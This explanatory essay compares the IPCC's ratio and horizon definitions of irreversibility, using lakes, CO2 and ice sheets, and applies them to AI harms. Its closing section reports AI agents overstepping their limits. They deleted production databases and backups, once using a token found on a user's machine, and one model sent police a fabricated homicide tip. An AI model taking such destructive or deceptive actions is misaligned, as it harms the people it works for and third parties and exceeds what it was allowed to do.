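# Defining irreversibility by recovery time: the IPCC's definition and its application to AI

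## Disturbance, recovery and the meanings of "irreversible"

In environmental science, a change is irreversible if the earlier state cannot return, or cannot return soon enough to matter. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a changed state as irreversible when natural recovery from it takes too long. Lawmakers and researchers now use the same word for harms from artificial intelligence, such as deleted data or a loss of human control. Judging whether the climate definition suits those harms requires a few terms, most of which come from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

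A system is whatever part of the world someone has chosen to study, such as a lake, a database or a profession. Its state is the set of values that describe it at a given moment. A disturbance is an event or pressure that moves the system out of its earlier state, and the disturbance time is how long the system takes to reach the changed state. The baseline is the state that counts as restored, either the earlier state or the state that would have existed without the disturbance. A recovery curve plots the system's distance from the baseline over time. The recovery time is how long the system takes to return to within a stated tolerance of the baseline. Recovery is natural if it happens without deliberate repair, and assisted if someone repairs the damage.

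A disturbance can be a single event or a lasting change in conditions. Meyer (2015), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, uses this distinction to sort ecologists' many definitions of resilience. A tanker spill changes a lake's state once, and the lake can start to clear immediately, whereas a pipe that discharges sewage every day changes the lake's conditions, and recovery can't begin until the discharge stops.

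### How long a lake takes to clear

Rainey (1967), in *Natural Displacement of Pollution from the Great Lakes*, worked out how fast a lake would clean itself if all pollution stopped. The model is simple. Water enters and leaves at the same rate R, and the pollution mixes evenly through the lake's volume V. Clean water then flushes the lake, and the concentration of pollution falls from its starting value C₀ along the curve

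C(t) = C₀ · e^(−Rt/V)

The ratio V/R is the average time that water stays in the lake. For Lake Erie it is 2.6 years. The outflow carries away the same fraction of the remaining pollution each year, so the curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. If ε is the share of the original pollution that someone will tolerate, the recovery time is (V/R) · ln(1/ε). For Erie that gives:

| Pollution removed | Pollution remaining | Recovery time |
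|---|---|---|
| 63% | 37% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 10% | 6.0 years |
| 95% | 5% | 7.8 years |
| 99% | 1% | 12.0 years |

Every row describes the same lake, but the recovery time depends on the threshold for calling it recovered. A threshold of 63% gives a recovery time one third as long as a threshold of 95%. Each tenfold tightening of the tolerance adds six years, and the concentration never reaches exactly zero.

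Kittel, Heitzig and colleagues (2016), in *Timing of Transients*, point out that in a large class of systems, not only lakes, the exact time to reach the resting state is infinite. Researchers usually measure the time until the system comes within some small distance of that state instead, but the result depends heavily on the distance chosen. It can also jump when the distance changes slightly, because a system that overshoots may come within that distance, move away and return. The result also changes with the variables used to measure the system.

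Kittel and colleagues propose two measures that don't require choosing a tolerance. The first is the delay between two recoveries. In Rainey's model, a Lake Erie that starts twice as polluted recovers 1.8 years later than the cleaner one, whatever the tolerance. The second adds up the distance from the resting state over the whole recovery, which can represent the total damage suffered. Neither measure gives the duration of a single recovery, which a recovery-time definition of irreversibility has to compare with another duration. Measuring that duration requires a stated tolerance.

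Rainey also calculated how pollution builds up in a clean lake. Under a constant inflow of pollution, Erie reaches 90% of its final concentration in about six years. Losing 90% of the pollution later takes just as long, so disturbance time and recovery time are equal in this model. Lake Superior holds about 27 times as much water as Erie, so the same spill would raise its concentration far less. But its large volume also makes recovery slow, because water stays in the lake for an average of 189 years.

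Real lakes depart from the curve, as Rainey warned, because water forms layers and sediments take up and release material. Jeppesen et al. reviewed 35 long-term studies of lakes after cuts in phosphorus, the nutrient in sewage and fertilizer that feeds algae. Phosphorus stored in the sediment seeped back into the water and delayed recovery. Most lakes took 10 to 15 years to settle at a new phosphorus level, and how fast water flushed through them made little difference. This considerably weakens Rainey's formula as a forecast for phosphorus, but the formula still illustrates what a tolerance does. Recovery is even slower in modelling that the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024) describes, where most improvements in water quality lag behind the phosphorus cuts for the first 40 to 50 years and the lake ends in a new state with moderate nutrient loads.

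Recovery time also depends on which quantity is measured. Lake Washington, beside Seattle, received growing amounts of treated sewage from 1941 until a regional authority diverted it, ending the last discharge in February 1968. King County's *Lake Washington Story* reports that phosphorus fell from 70 parts per billion to about 16. The water was clear to a depth of 30 inches in 1964, 10 feet in 1968, and 17 to 20 feet in later years. In *Sixty years of Lake Washington*, Edmondson (1994), a zoologist who had studied the lake for decades, recalls a bet with a Swiss lake scientist who expected a much slower recovery. Edmondson won in 1971, when the water became clearer than it had been at its clearest in 1950.

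By that measure the lake recovered about three years after the last discharge. If recovery also required the disappearance of *Oscillatoria*, the cyanobacterium whose blooms had signalled the lake's decline, it took eight years, until 1976. Sewage had already been flowing for nine years by 1950, so the 1950 benchmark was not the lake's undisturbed condition.

Pooled recovery figures can hide differences in what counts as the baseline. Stockholm University's *Nutrient pollution "diets" work, but they take time* reports on a synthesis of 89 studies, in which lakes and coastal areas had regained less than half of baseline conditions 20 years after action began. "Baseline" there covers the conditions before the pollution, the conditions at an undisturbed site nearby, and a restoration target. *Modeling social resilience* (2023) notes that evolving systems never return to an identical state, and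 that ecologists often accept a return to "near-normal".

### Irreversibility in physics

Physics has a stricter standard for calling a process reversible. In *Bluff your way in the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Uffink separates several meanings of "irreversible" that physicists tend to conflate. In the most common one, a process is reversible if it runs so slowly and gently that the system stays close to equilibrium throughout, like moving a cup of tea filled to the brim without spilling any. Real processes run at a finite speed, so they can only approximate this.

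A different meaning, which Uffink calls "irrecoverability", goes back to the physicist Max Planck and is closer to everyday speech. In this sense, a process that takes a system from state s₁ to state s₂, and its surroundings from Z₁ to Z₂, is reversible only if some other process, available in the actual world and not merely in theory, can return the system to s₁ and the surroundings to Z₁. The return need not retrace the original steps, but it must be complete, which includes restoring everything the repair itself used up.

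Few repairs could count as reversals in Planck's sense, because the repair itself changes something else. Even if Lake Washington had returned to its exact condition of 1940, the pumps that carried the sewage away would still have turned fuel into waste heat. Reheating a cold cup of tea restores the tea but not the gas that the power station burned. The pollution of the lake, the cooling of the tea and the extinction of a species are all irreversible in this sense, so it can't be used to distinguish a nuisance from a catastrophe.

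Irreversibility in the physical sense can be ranked by degree, but the ranking has little to do with harm. Planck treated the increase in entropy, a quantity that never falls in an isolated system, as a universal measure of irreversibility. By that measure, boiling a kettle is more irreversible than wiping the only copy of a hospital's records, because it produces far more entropy.

The same difficulty arises outside physics. In *Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time flows. He considers two narrower readings, one based on the value of keeping options open for an uncertain future and the other on losses that are distinctive or even unique. A definition by recovery time narrows the word differently, because it leaves out the waste heat, allows an approximate return and depends on how long that return takes.

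### Relative and categorical irreversibility

Environmental scientists often use the word "irreversible" but seldom define it. For their systematic review *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues searched three literature databases for natural-science articles on human-caused environmental change and found 14,705 records. They screened about a third of these by hand, with the help of a machine-learning tool that sorted likely candidates, and then screened 996 articles in full. In 91 articles, "irreversible", "reversible" or the related nouns played a key role in the argument, the rationale or the results. Another 319 used the words only in passing.

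Of the 91 articles with substantive use, only 23 (25.3%) gave a definition, though more than half made irreversibility or reversibility a key criterion of the research. Just under a fifth gave no clear time scale. Among the articles that used the words in passing, 38.1% contained a warning, which fits the reviewers' view that the term carries a value judgement as well as a description.

Buhr and colleagues allow that specialists in one field may share an unstated meaning that serves them well enough, so the missing definitions do not prove that the scientists were confused. They are concerned about readers from other fields. They searched only in English and only for words built on "reversib" and "irreversib", and they left out research centred on human well-being or on combined social and ecological systems. The 25.3% is therefore a finding about natural scientists, not an estimate for writing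 on AI.

The review's most useful result is its distinction between two senses of "irreversible". In the relative sense, a change is irreversible on one scale of time or space but may be reversible on a larger one. Rainey expected pollution in Lake Superior to take hundreds of years to wash out, so it would be irreversible over a human lifetime but reversible over ten thousand years. Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023) applies this sense to ice sheets, which it describes as "technically reversible" but not on time scales that matter to today's decision makers. Both of the IPCC's definitions are relative.

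In the categorical sense, there is no return on any scale. Extinction is the standard example. Buhr and colleagues also list total collapse and heavy water pollution, though including pollution seems inconsistent with Lake Washington's recovery. They concede that some people might dispute even the example of extinction, claiming that technology could bring species back. What counts as irreversible in this sense therefore depends partly on what people expect to be able to repair.

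Published definitions do not separate the two senses. Among those that Buhr and colleagues collected, a 2012 definition by Boucher and colleagues covers both a system that cannot return to its initial state and one that returns far too slowly to be practical for humans. In 2021, Rosier and colleagues had to coin "permanently irreversible" for the stronger case. A 2014 definition by the climate scientist Tim Lenton does not mention duration. Under it, a change is irreversible if the system does not recover when the pressure drops back below the tipping point, and needs a larger change in pressure to recover. Two scientists could therefore agree on the facts about a melting ice sheet but disagree about whether its loss is irreversible.

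### The word in AI law and AI risk

The same looseness has consequences for AI. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure as a serious incident within two days, but it does not define "irreversible". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists signs of such a disruption, including essential records that nobody can reliably restore and equipment that takes years to replace. The first sign is close to the categorical sense of the word, and the second is relative. The duty to report applies from December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. Safety reports and arguments about catastrophic risk also use the word, often without defining it.

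Four cases put different parts of the recovery-time definition under strain:

- An AI agent deletes data in seconds, and recovery may take minutes or never happen, depending on the backups.
- People who hand a task to AI gradually lose the skill of doing it themselves.
- AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and people may or may not be able to regain it.
- Humanity goes extinct, which leaves nobody to recover and nobody to carry out repairs.

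## The IPCC's two definitions and how they differ

The IPCC's *Glossary* (2013), an annex to the physical-science volume of the Fifth Assessment Report, defines a changed state as irreversible if natural recovery takes "significantly longer" than the original change did. It gives the volume's time scale of interest as "centennial to millennial".

The IPCC's *Annex VII: Glossary* (2021), part of the Sixth Assessment Report, defines a changed state as irreversible if natural recovery "takes substantially longer than the timescale of interest". It drops the earlier definition's reference to the disturbance time. It also drops the sentence about centuries and millennia, so readers have to supply the time scale themselves.

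The 2013 definition is a ratio test because it depends on the ratio of recovery time to disturbance time. The 2021 definition is a horizon test, under which a change is irreversible if recovery takes much longer than a chosen period of interest, the horizon.

### How the wording changed

The IPCC kept using the ratio test for several years after 2013. The *Annexes* to its 2014 Synthesis Report replaced "significantly" with "substantially". A November 2018 draft of the *Glossary* for the special report on the ocean and the world's ice went back to "significantly", as did the 2019 version. The horizon test therefore entered the assessment reports only in 2021.

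| Report | How much longer recovery must take | Longer than what | Stated time scale of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Assessment, physical science (2013) | Significantly | Disturbance time | Centennial to millennial |
| Synthesis Report (2014) | Substantially | Disturbance time | Centennial to millennial |
| Special report on ocean and ice (2019) | Significantly | Disturbance time | Hundreds to thousands of years |
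| Sixth Assessment, physical science (2021) | Substantially | Time scale of interest | None |

The published comments on the glossary's second draft don't explain the change. Experts and governments review IPCC drafts, and the IPCC publishes their comments with replies. Nobody mentions the entry on irreversibility in the 34 pages of the IPCC's *Second Order Draft Review Comments and Responses* for the 2021 glossary. The editors' standard reply to comments was that the glossary was not formally part of that review, but that they had considered the comment. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the working group and helped edit the glossary, wrote that it was "difficult to track what definitions have been modified" since earlier reports, and why. An explanation may still exist in comments on other chapters or drafts.

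The 2021 wording seems to be the latest. A June 2025 copy of the IPCC's online *Glossary* lists no report from the current (seventh) cycle, and a third-party copy dated May 2026 still has the sixth cycle's terms.

### The definition clause by clause

Both entries begin with a "perturbed state". The phrase covers harmful and beneficial changes of any origin. In the 2013 glossary's entry on climate feedbacks, a perturbation can come from outside the climate system or from its own variability. "Perturbed" implies an earlier state, but neither entry identifies it. The phrase also suggests that the system has reached a definite new state. That description fits a lake after a tanker spill better than an atmosphere in which carbon dioxide (CO2) is still accumulating, because each year brings a new perturbed state with its own disturbance and recovery times.

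A "dynamical system" is one whose state changes over time according to rules. The IPCC's 2013 entry on chaos uses the climate as an example, where the rules are "nonlinear deterministic equations" and tiny initial differences can grow into large ones. The climate never repeats its exact weather, so it can recover only in its averages and its typical range of variation. Meteorologists conventionally average over 30 years, so a recovery is hard to confirm in much less time. The definition is not restricted to the climate and could also apply to a fishery, a computer network or a profession, although nobody has equations for a profession that are as good as those for the ocean.

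The restriction to "natural processes" matters more. It excludes deliberate repair, such as removing CO2 from the air with machines. The 2021 glossary describes natural systems as those that "would operate independently of human activities", and human systems as those in which organizations and institutions play a major role, such as political, economic and technological systems. Read literally, the definition would make nearly any lasting change to a school, a bank or a database irreversible, because these systems can't recover without human activity. The drafters probably weren't thinking of human systems.

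Both entries describe a state as irreversible "on a given timescale". In the 2021 entry, this phrase refers to the period against which the reader measures recovery. The 2013 entry compares two other durations and does not use the given timescale. The sentence about centuries and millennia may have worked as a filter, limiting the report's concern to changes that pass the ratio test and take hundreds or thousands of years to undo. The 2019 wording, "the recovery time scale of interest", supports this reading.

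If that reading is right, the 2021 edit changed more than what recovery time is compared with. Suppose the time scale of interest is 1,000 years and recovery from a change takes 500. Under the older entries, the recovery falls within the time scale, and the change counts as irreversible if it happened quickly enough. Under the 2021 entry, a change is irreversible only if recovery takes longer than the time scale of interest, so a reader who kept the 1,000-year time scale would have to call the same change reversible.

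The IPCC already used "irreversible" loosely with respect to time scale. Its 2019 glossary describes a type of retreat by glaciers resting on a seabed that slopes down towards the interior as irreversible "on the decadal to centennial time scale". That is mostly shorter than the hundreds to thousands of years in the glossary's entry on irreversibility.

Recovery must take "significantly" or "substantially" longer than the disturbance, but no edition gives a number, so readers might disagree about whether a recovery three times as long qualifies. "Significantly" may also mislead scientists, who often use it to describe the result of a statistical test.

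### The two tests as inequalities

Let D be the disturbance time, T the recovery time and H the horizon. Let k be a number greater than 1 that stands for "substantially longer". The changed state is irreversible

- by the ratio test if T > k · D
- by the horizon test if T > k · H

If both tests use the same k, they give different results only when the recovery time lies between k · D and k · H. This range widens as the difference between the disturbance time D and the horizon H grows, and the tests always agree when the two are equal.

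The table below uses k = 2 and a horizon of 20 years. Both numbers are arbitrary, but they give one example of each combination.

| | Horizon test: irreversible | Horizon test: reversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Ratio test: irreversible** | Warming from CO2, which built up over about 150 years and persists for more than 1,000 | Volcanic haze in the upper atmosphere, which forms within weeks and clears within a few years |
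| **Ratio test: reversible** | A change made over 50 years and undone in 60 | Pollution in Rainey's model of Lake Erie, which takes about six years to build up and six to clear |

The change made over 50 years and undone in 60 shows the main weakness of the ratio test. Recovery takes only 1.2 times as long as the disturbance did, so the change counts as reversible, yet someone who was 25 when recovery began would be 85 when it ended. Under the horizon test, the change counts as irreversible if the horizon is 20 years. If the horizon is 40 years, roughly the length of a career, it might not, because recovery takes only 1.5 times as long as the horizon. Whether that is "substantially longer" depends on k.

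Volcanic haze is the opposite case. An eruption fills the upper atmosphere with particles so quickly that almost any recovery is long by comparison. Under the ratio test alone, a haze that clears in three years counts as irreversible, though few people would call it that. If the 2013 sentence about centuries and millennia is a filter, it would exclude so short a recovery.

Under the ratio test, damage done in five minutes and repaired in six gets the same result as damage done over 5,000 years and repaired over 6,000, because only the ratio of the two times matters. The horizon test is based only on how long people must live with the damage, regardless of how quickly it occurred.

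The ratio test still has advantages. It compares how long a system takes to break down with how long it takes to recover, which matters to anyone who plans to wait before acting. If a system breaks down in one year and takes 50 to recover, responding a year late can mean decades of recovery. The test also relies on two durations that scientists can in principle measure, whereas choosing a time horizon requires a judgement about what matters.

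But the ratio test can also classify a larger change as reversible and a smaller one as irreversible, as a calculation with Rainey's figures shows. Under a constant inflow of pollution, Lake Superior would reach 90% of its final concentration after 435 years, and clean water would then take another 435 years to remove 90% of the pollution. The ratio is 1, so the change counts as reversible. If the pollution stopped after only 50 years, the concentration would have reached just 23% of its final level, but removing 90% of it would still take 435 years. The ratio would then be 8.7, so the change would count as irreversible.

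Comparing recovery time with disturbance time makes the lake with a quarter of the pollution look worse. The calculation sets the target as a percentage, but the result holds even if both lakes have to fall to the same concentration. The less polluted one then needs 179 years, which is still 3.6 times its disturbance time. With a horizon of 20 years, both lakes count as irreversible under the horizon test, and their recovery times show that the less polluted one will be clean sooner.

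### Carbon dioxide, ice and ocean currents

For atmospheric CO2, even the recovery time depends on which glossary figure one uses. A molecule of CO2 stays in the air for about four years before the ocean or a plant absorbs it. This turnover time doesn't measure recovery, because much of the absorbed gas soon returns to the air. The 2013 glossary therefore also gives an adjustment time, which is how long an added pulse of gas takes to decay. It puts this at about 100 years and notes that decay is faster at first and slower later.

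No single time scale describes how atmospheric CO2 recovers from a pulse of emissions, because some of the processes that remove carbon take months and others take hundreds of thousands of years. If CO2 decayed exponentially with a time scale of 100 years, about 0.005% of a pulse would remain after 1,000 years. According to the IPCC's 2021 glossary, 15 to 40% remains for longer than 1,000 years, and 10 to 25% remains for about ten thousand years. In the review of the second draft, Masson-Delmotte had asked the editors to qualify the 100-year figure, and the corresponding passage of the 2021 glossary includes these percentages.

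The recovery time depends heavily on the chosen tolerance. Recovery takes less than 1,000 years if it counts as complete when half of the added CO2 remains, but more than 10,000 years if only 5% can remain.

*Chapter 4* of the IPCC's 2021 report has a table of how long changes in other parts of the climate would last if the forcing were reversed. Forcing is an outside influence, such as added CO2, that alters the planet's energy balance. The table below compares those recovery times, and the glossary's figures for CO2, with rough disturbance times for the changes so far, again using k = 2. The Atlantic overturning circulation is the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south.

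| Quantity | Disturbance time | Recovery time | Ratio test | Horizon of 100 years | Horizon of 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric CO2 (5% tolerance) | Over two centuries | Over 10,000 years | Irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| Ocean heat | Over a century | Centuries or longer | Probably irreversible | Probably irreversible | Unclear |
| Sea level | Over a century | Centuries to millennia | Probably irreversible | Irreversible | Unclear |
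| Greenland ice sheet | Decades | Millennia | Irreversible | Irreversible | Probably irreversible |
| Arctic summer sea ice | Decades | Years to decades | Reversible | Reversible | Reversible |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | Decades | Centuries | Irreversible | Probably irreversible | Reversible |

The ratio test and the horizon test agree on CO2 and on Arctic summer sea ice, which follows the temperature closely and would return soon after the air and the ocean surface cooled. They disagree on the Atlantic overturning circulation. In simulations that hold warming at a fixed level, the circulation weakens for decades and then recovers over centuries. This is irreversible under the ratio test because recovery takes several times as long as the weakening. But Chapter 4 classes it as reversible within centuries, which fits the horizon test only if the horizon is several centuries long.

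The same chapter classes a loss of tropical forest as irreversible for several decades, even though it classes a change that lasts for centuries as reversible. No single time horizon can produce both labels. They can be read as consistent if "irreversible for decades" sets a minimum recovery time and "reversible within centuries" sets a maximum, but then the labels add nothing to the durations.

Another problem with the ratio test is that it can classify the loss of a whole ice sheet as reversible but the loss of a small part as irreversible. In the table above, the ice loss so far, which took decades, counts as irreversible. A complete loss of the Greenland ice sheet would take millennia, and so would its regrowth, because an ice sheet forms as snow accumulates and compacts over thousands of years. If melting took 3,000 years and regrowth took 5,000, the complete loss would count as reversible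 with k = 2.

The *Technical Summary* of the IPCC's 2021 report, in a box on irreversibility and abrupt change, describes deep-ocean warming and sea level rise as continuing for millennia after surface temperatures first stabilize, and as irreversible on "human time scales". This applies the horizon test without specifying the horizon, which could be an election cycle, a working life or all of recorded history. The vagueness matters little for sea level, because recovery takes longer than nearly any period a planner would consider.

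That may be why the change of definition attracted so little notice. The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014) quotes the IPCC's conclusion, under the ratio test, that "most aspects of the climate change resulting from CO2 emissions are irreversible". Seven years later, IISD's *IPCC assessment of climate change science finds many changes are irreversible* reports that the IPCC's summary for policymakers described many changes as "irreversible for centuries to millennia", especially those in the ocean, ice sheets and sea level. The main message was much the same under either test, but the two tests may disagree in a field where damage takes seconds or recovery takes a few years.

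### Warming after emissions stop

The best-known case for calling climate change irreversible is older than both glossary entries. In *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*, Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009) used a simplified model of the Earth system to simulate CO2 emissions that grow, peak and then stop completely. They found that surface temperatures do not drop significantly for at least 1,000 years after emissions stop.

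As the ocean and the land absorb CO2 and its concentration in the atmosphere falls, the surface temperature stays roughly level because two slow processes nearly cancel out. The remaining CO2 traps less heat, which by itself would lower the temperature. But the ocean also cools the surface less over time. While the planet is warming, the ocean keeps the surface cooler by absorbing much of the extra heat, but it absorbs less as the deep ocean warms up. This cooling effect fades at about the same rate as the warming influence of CO2.

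Solomon and colleagues also estimated that if CO2 peaked at 450 to 600 parts per million, several regions would have lasting reductions in dry-season rainfall comparable to those of the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s. If CO2 exceeded 600 parts per million during this century, they estimated, the expansion of warming seawater would eventually raise sea level by at least 0.4 to 1.0 metres. This is a lower limit because it leaves out melting glaciers and ice sheets.

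"Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions" (2009) defined "irreversible" as lasting beyond the year 3000, assuming no technology for removing gases from the air or cooling the planet. This is a horizon test with a horizon of about 1,000 years, and it was published twelve years before the IPCC adopted a horizon test in its assessment glossary. Gian-Kasper Plattner, one of the paper's co-authors, later co-edited the IPCC's 2013 report, whose glossary uses the ratio test instead. The warming passes both tests because it built up over a century or two and lasts beyond the year 3000.

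### When the recovery clock starts

In their simulations, Solomon and colleagues measure recovery from when emissions reach zero. Neither glossary entry specifies a starting point. The measurement could start when the pressure on a system stops growing, when people stop adding to that pressure, or when conditions return to their earlier level. The last two are close together for a lake polluted by a single pipe, because closing the pipe ends the inflow at once, but they may be more than a thousand years apart for the climate.

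The recovery time for Arctic summer sea ice depends heavily on when the measurement starts. According to the 2021 report, the ice would return within years to decades, but only if the forcing were reversed and temperatures fell. Its loss is therefore one of the most reversible changes in the table when recovery is measured from the return of cooler conditions. But if people only stop emitting CO2, temperatures stay high for a millennium, so the loss measured from the end of emissions lasts about as long as the warming.

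The problem is worse because the glossary's definition counts only recovery through natural processes. Reversing the forcing within a few decades or centuries would almost certainly require people to remove CO2 from the air or cool the planet in some other way, so calling sea ice loss reversible depends on deliberate intervention that the definition leaves out. One can avoid the contradiction by saying that people reverse the forcing and natural processes then restore the ice, but then the label "reversible" applies only to the second stage.

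For the Atlantic overturning circulation, recovery time is counted from yet another point, when warming stops increasing. In the simulations with stabilized warming, the circulation begins to recover while the planet is still hot.

For sea level, even the disturbance time is uncertain, because the sea goes on rising for centuries after temperatures level off, as the deep ocean warms and the ice sheets adjust. The disturbance lasts a century or two if it ends when the warming stops, but it may last for millennia if it ends when the sea reaches its highest level. Under the ratio test, the change is more likely to count as reversible with the longer disturbance time, even though the sea has risen further.

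A usable statement of recovery time therefore has to include the event from which the time is counted. Readers can check the claim that a loss of ice is reversible only once someone adds what has to happen first, as in "The ice returns within decades of the temperature falling to its earlier level."

### Irreversible but avoidable

Confusion about the starting point has also led people to think that further warming is inevitable. The IPCC's 2013 glossary defines several versions of "climate change commitment", the change still to come from what people have already done. The constant composition commitment, often called warming "in the pipeline", is the warming that would still occur if the composition of the atmosphere stayed at today's values, because the ocean takes time to warm. The zero emission commitment is the change that would follow if emissions stopped altogether.

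Matthews and Solomon (2013), in *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable*, argue that people had confused holding the atmosphere's composition constant with ending emissions. Holding it constant would require people to keep emitting, because the ocean and the land would otherwise draw the CO2 concentration down. The further warming expected at constant composition, known as "warming in the pipeline", is therefore partly a consequence of emissions that haven't happened yet. If CO2 emissions stopped, the temperature would stay about where it was for a very long time.

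In their account, "irreversible" describes warming that past CO2 emissions have already caused, while "unavoidable" describes warming still to come. Future emissions will largely determine how much more warming there is. A change can also be unavoidable but reversible. For example, nobody can prevent a volcano from erupting, but the haze clears within a few years.

The argument is about surface temperature and applies less well to sea level. Some further sea level rise is unavoidable, and irreversible over most time horizons, because the deep ocean and the ice sheets are still responding to past warming. How much the sea rises beyond that depends on future warming. Over the next 2,000 years, the IPCC expects a rise of about 2 to 3 metres if people limit warming to 1.5°C, and 19 to 22 metres if it reaches 5°C.

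## Damage done in seconds: the two tests applied to AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, such as a web browser or a database. Many of these actions take only seconds, which is a problem for the ratio test.

Suppose an agent deletes a company's data in 10 seconds, and the company restores all of it from a backup in 10 hours. Recovery takes 3,600 times as long as the deletion. With k = 2, the loss is irreversible under the ratio test because recovery takes more than 20 seconds, but no one at the company would call it irreversible, since they have all the data back.

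The same thing happens with almost any mistake an agent makes. Software acts in seconds or less, but repair is usually much slower because someone has to notice the damage, find its cause, get access to a backup, copy the data and check the result. Recovery therefore takes hundreds or thousands of times as long as the disturbance, and nearly every change an agent makes counts as irreversible. The label then can't distinguish a mistake that takes an afternoon to repair from one that destroys an archive.

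Deleted files don't grow back, so "recovery" here includes deliberate repair, which the IPCC's definitions leave out.

Raising k doesn't fix the ratio test. The restored data would count as reversible only if k were at least 3,600. The ratio for atmospheric CO2, with a 5% tolerance, is only about 50, so a k that high would make the CO2 count as reversible too. Using the 2013 sentence about centuries and millennia as a filter would be too strict, because it would exclude a database that stayed lost for 50 years.

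The ratio test in effect uses the disturbance time as its horizon. For a 10-second deletion, the test is whether recovery takes much longer than 10 seconds, a period that matters to almost nobody. With a horizon test, the company can choose a period it cares about. If that period is a day, the loss is reversible because recovery takes 10 hours. For an ambulance service that can manage without its records for only 10 minutes, the same loss is irreversible.

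### Two deleted databases

On the evening of 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and storage. He later published a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on alexeyondata.

Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes online infrastructure and keeps a record of what it has built. That record was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to build new ones. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to remove the duplicates. He also copied the record from his old computer so that the agent could compare the old and new systems. The agent loaded the record, which listed the live systems of a course platform called DataTalks.Club, then ran the command that deletes everything Terraform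 has built.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February, about 10 pm | Grigorev starts deploying the website |
| About 11 pm | The agent deletes the platform's systems, and Grigorev soon finds the site down |
| 27 February, about 12:30 am | AWS staff find a snapshot of the database that Grigorev can't see |
| About 10 pm | The database is back, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone |

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. The command also deleted the automatic snapshots that should have protected it. Grigorev puts the recovery at 24 hours, although the rounded times in the timeline give 23. If the deletion took ten minutes, recovery took 144 times as long as the deletion. A week is a reasonable horizon for a course that runs for months, and over that horizon the loss was reversible.

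At 11:30 pm, Grigorev could not have known whether AWS still had a copy of the data. The recovery time was about a day if it did and infinite if it didn't, in which case the loss for the older courses would have been permanent. Both tests need a recovery time, which the people involved may only be able to guess during an incident.

PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its data faster. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. If recovery took those 30 hours, the ratio of recovery time to deletion time is 12,000.

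The agent had found an access token on a user's machine and sent a deletion request directly to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that such requests ran immediately, "with no way to undo it". The customer could not reverse the deletion, but Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware also reported its return.

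Railway has since changed its system so that deletions requested this way become final only after 48 hours. The delay gives people time to step in, which nine seconds did not. The disturbance time still matters because it affects whether anyone could stop the damage before it is complete, which is a separate question from whether anyone can repair it afterwards.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of editing. If the editors had to redo the work, recovery would take months. The ratio test puts this loss in the same class as the one at PocketOS, but if the horizon is the few weeks before release, only the lost edit is irreversible.

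### Counting the build-up

A defender of the ratio test could reply that these disturbances lasted longer than the final command. The mistakes that lead to damage often begin long before it occurs, and counting them makes the disturbance time longer and the ratio smaller.

Whether this reply works in Grigorev's case depends on when the disturbance began. If it began when he started deploying the website at 10 pm, it lasted an hour and the ratio is 24, which still makes the loss irreversible with k = 2. The loss would be reversible only if the disturbance lasted at least 12 hours. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop. If the disturbance began with that mistake, it may have lasted days or weeks, which would make the loss reversible. It could even have begun earlier, when Grigorev decided, against the agent's advice, to run two projects on shared infrastructure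 to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

The result therefore depends on the starting point chosen, but disturbance time covers only the period in which the system itself is changing. In Rainey's model of Lake Erie, pollution rises throughout the six-year build-up, so those years belong to the disturbance. The course database, by contrast, was intact until the agent ran the deletion command. Earlier mistakes made its loss more likely but didn't remove any rows.

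Counting them would also have a strange effect. Suppose two companies lose identical databases and restore them in a day. One had left its backups badly configured for a year, and the other for an hour. If the build-up is included, the loss counts as reversible for the company that was careless for a year and irreversible for the other.

The reply works for damage that accumulates. If an agent corrupts a few customer records each day for three months, the disturbance time is three months, and a week-long repair is short by comparison. But the build-up is then part of the damage, and it would count under the ordinary definition anyway.

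### The time before anyone notices

Grigorev found the damage quickly because a website had stopped working. False information can sit in a working system for much longer. Recovery time has to include that wait, because the damage exists whether or not anyone knows about it:

recovery time = time to detection + time to report it to someone who can act + time to repair

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing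 someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic published its own account on 9 October.

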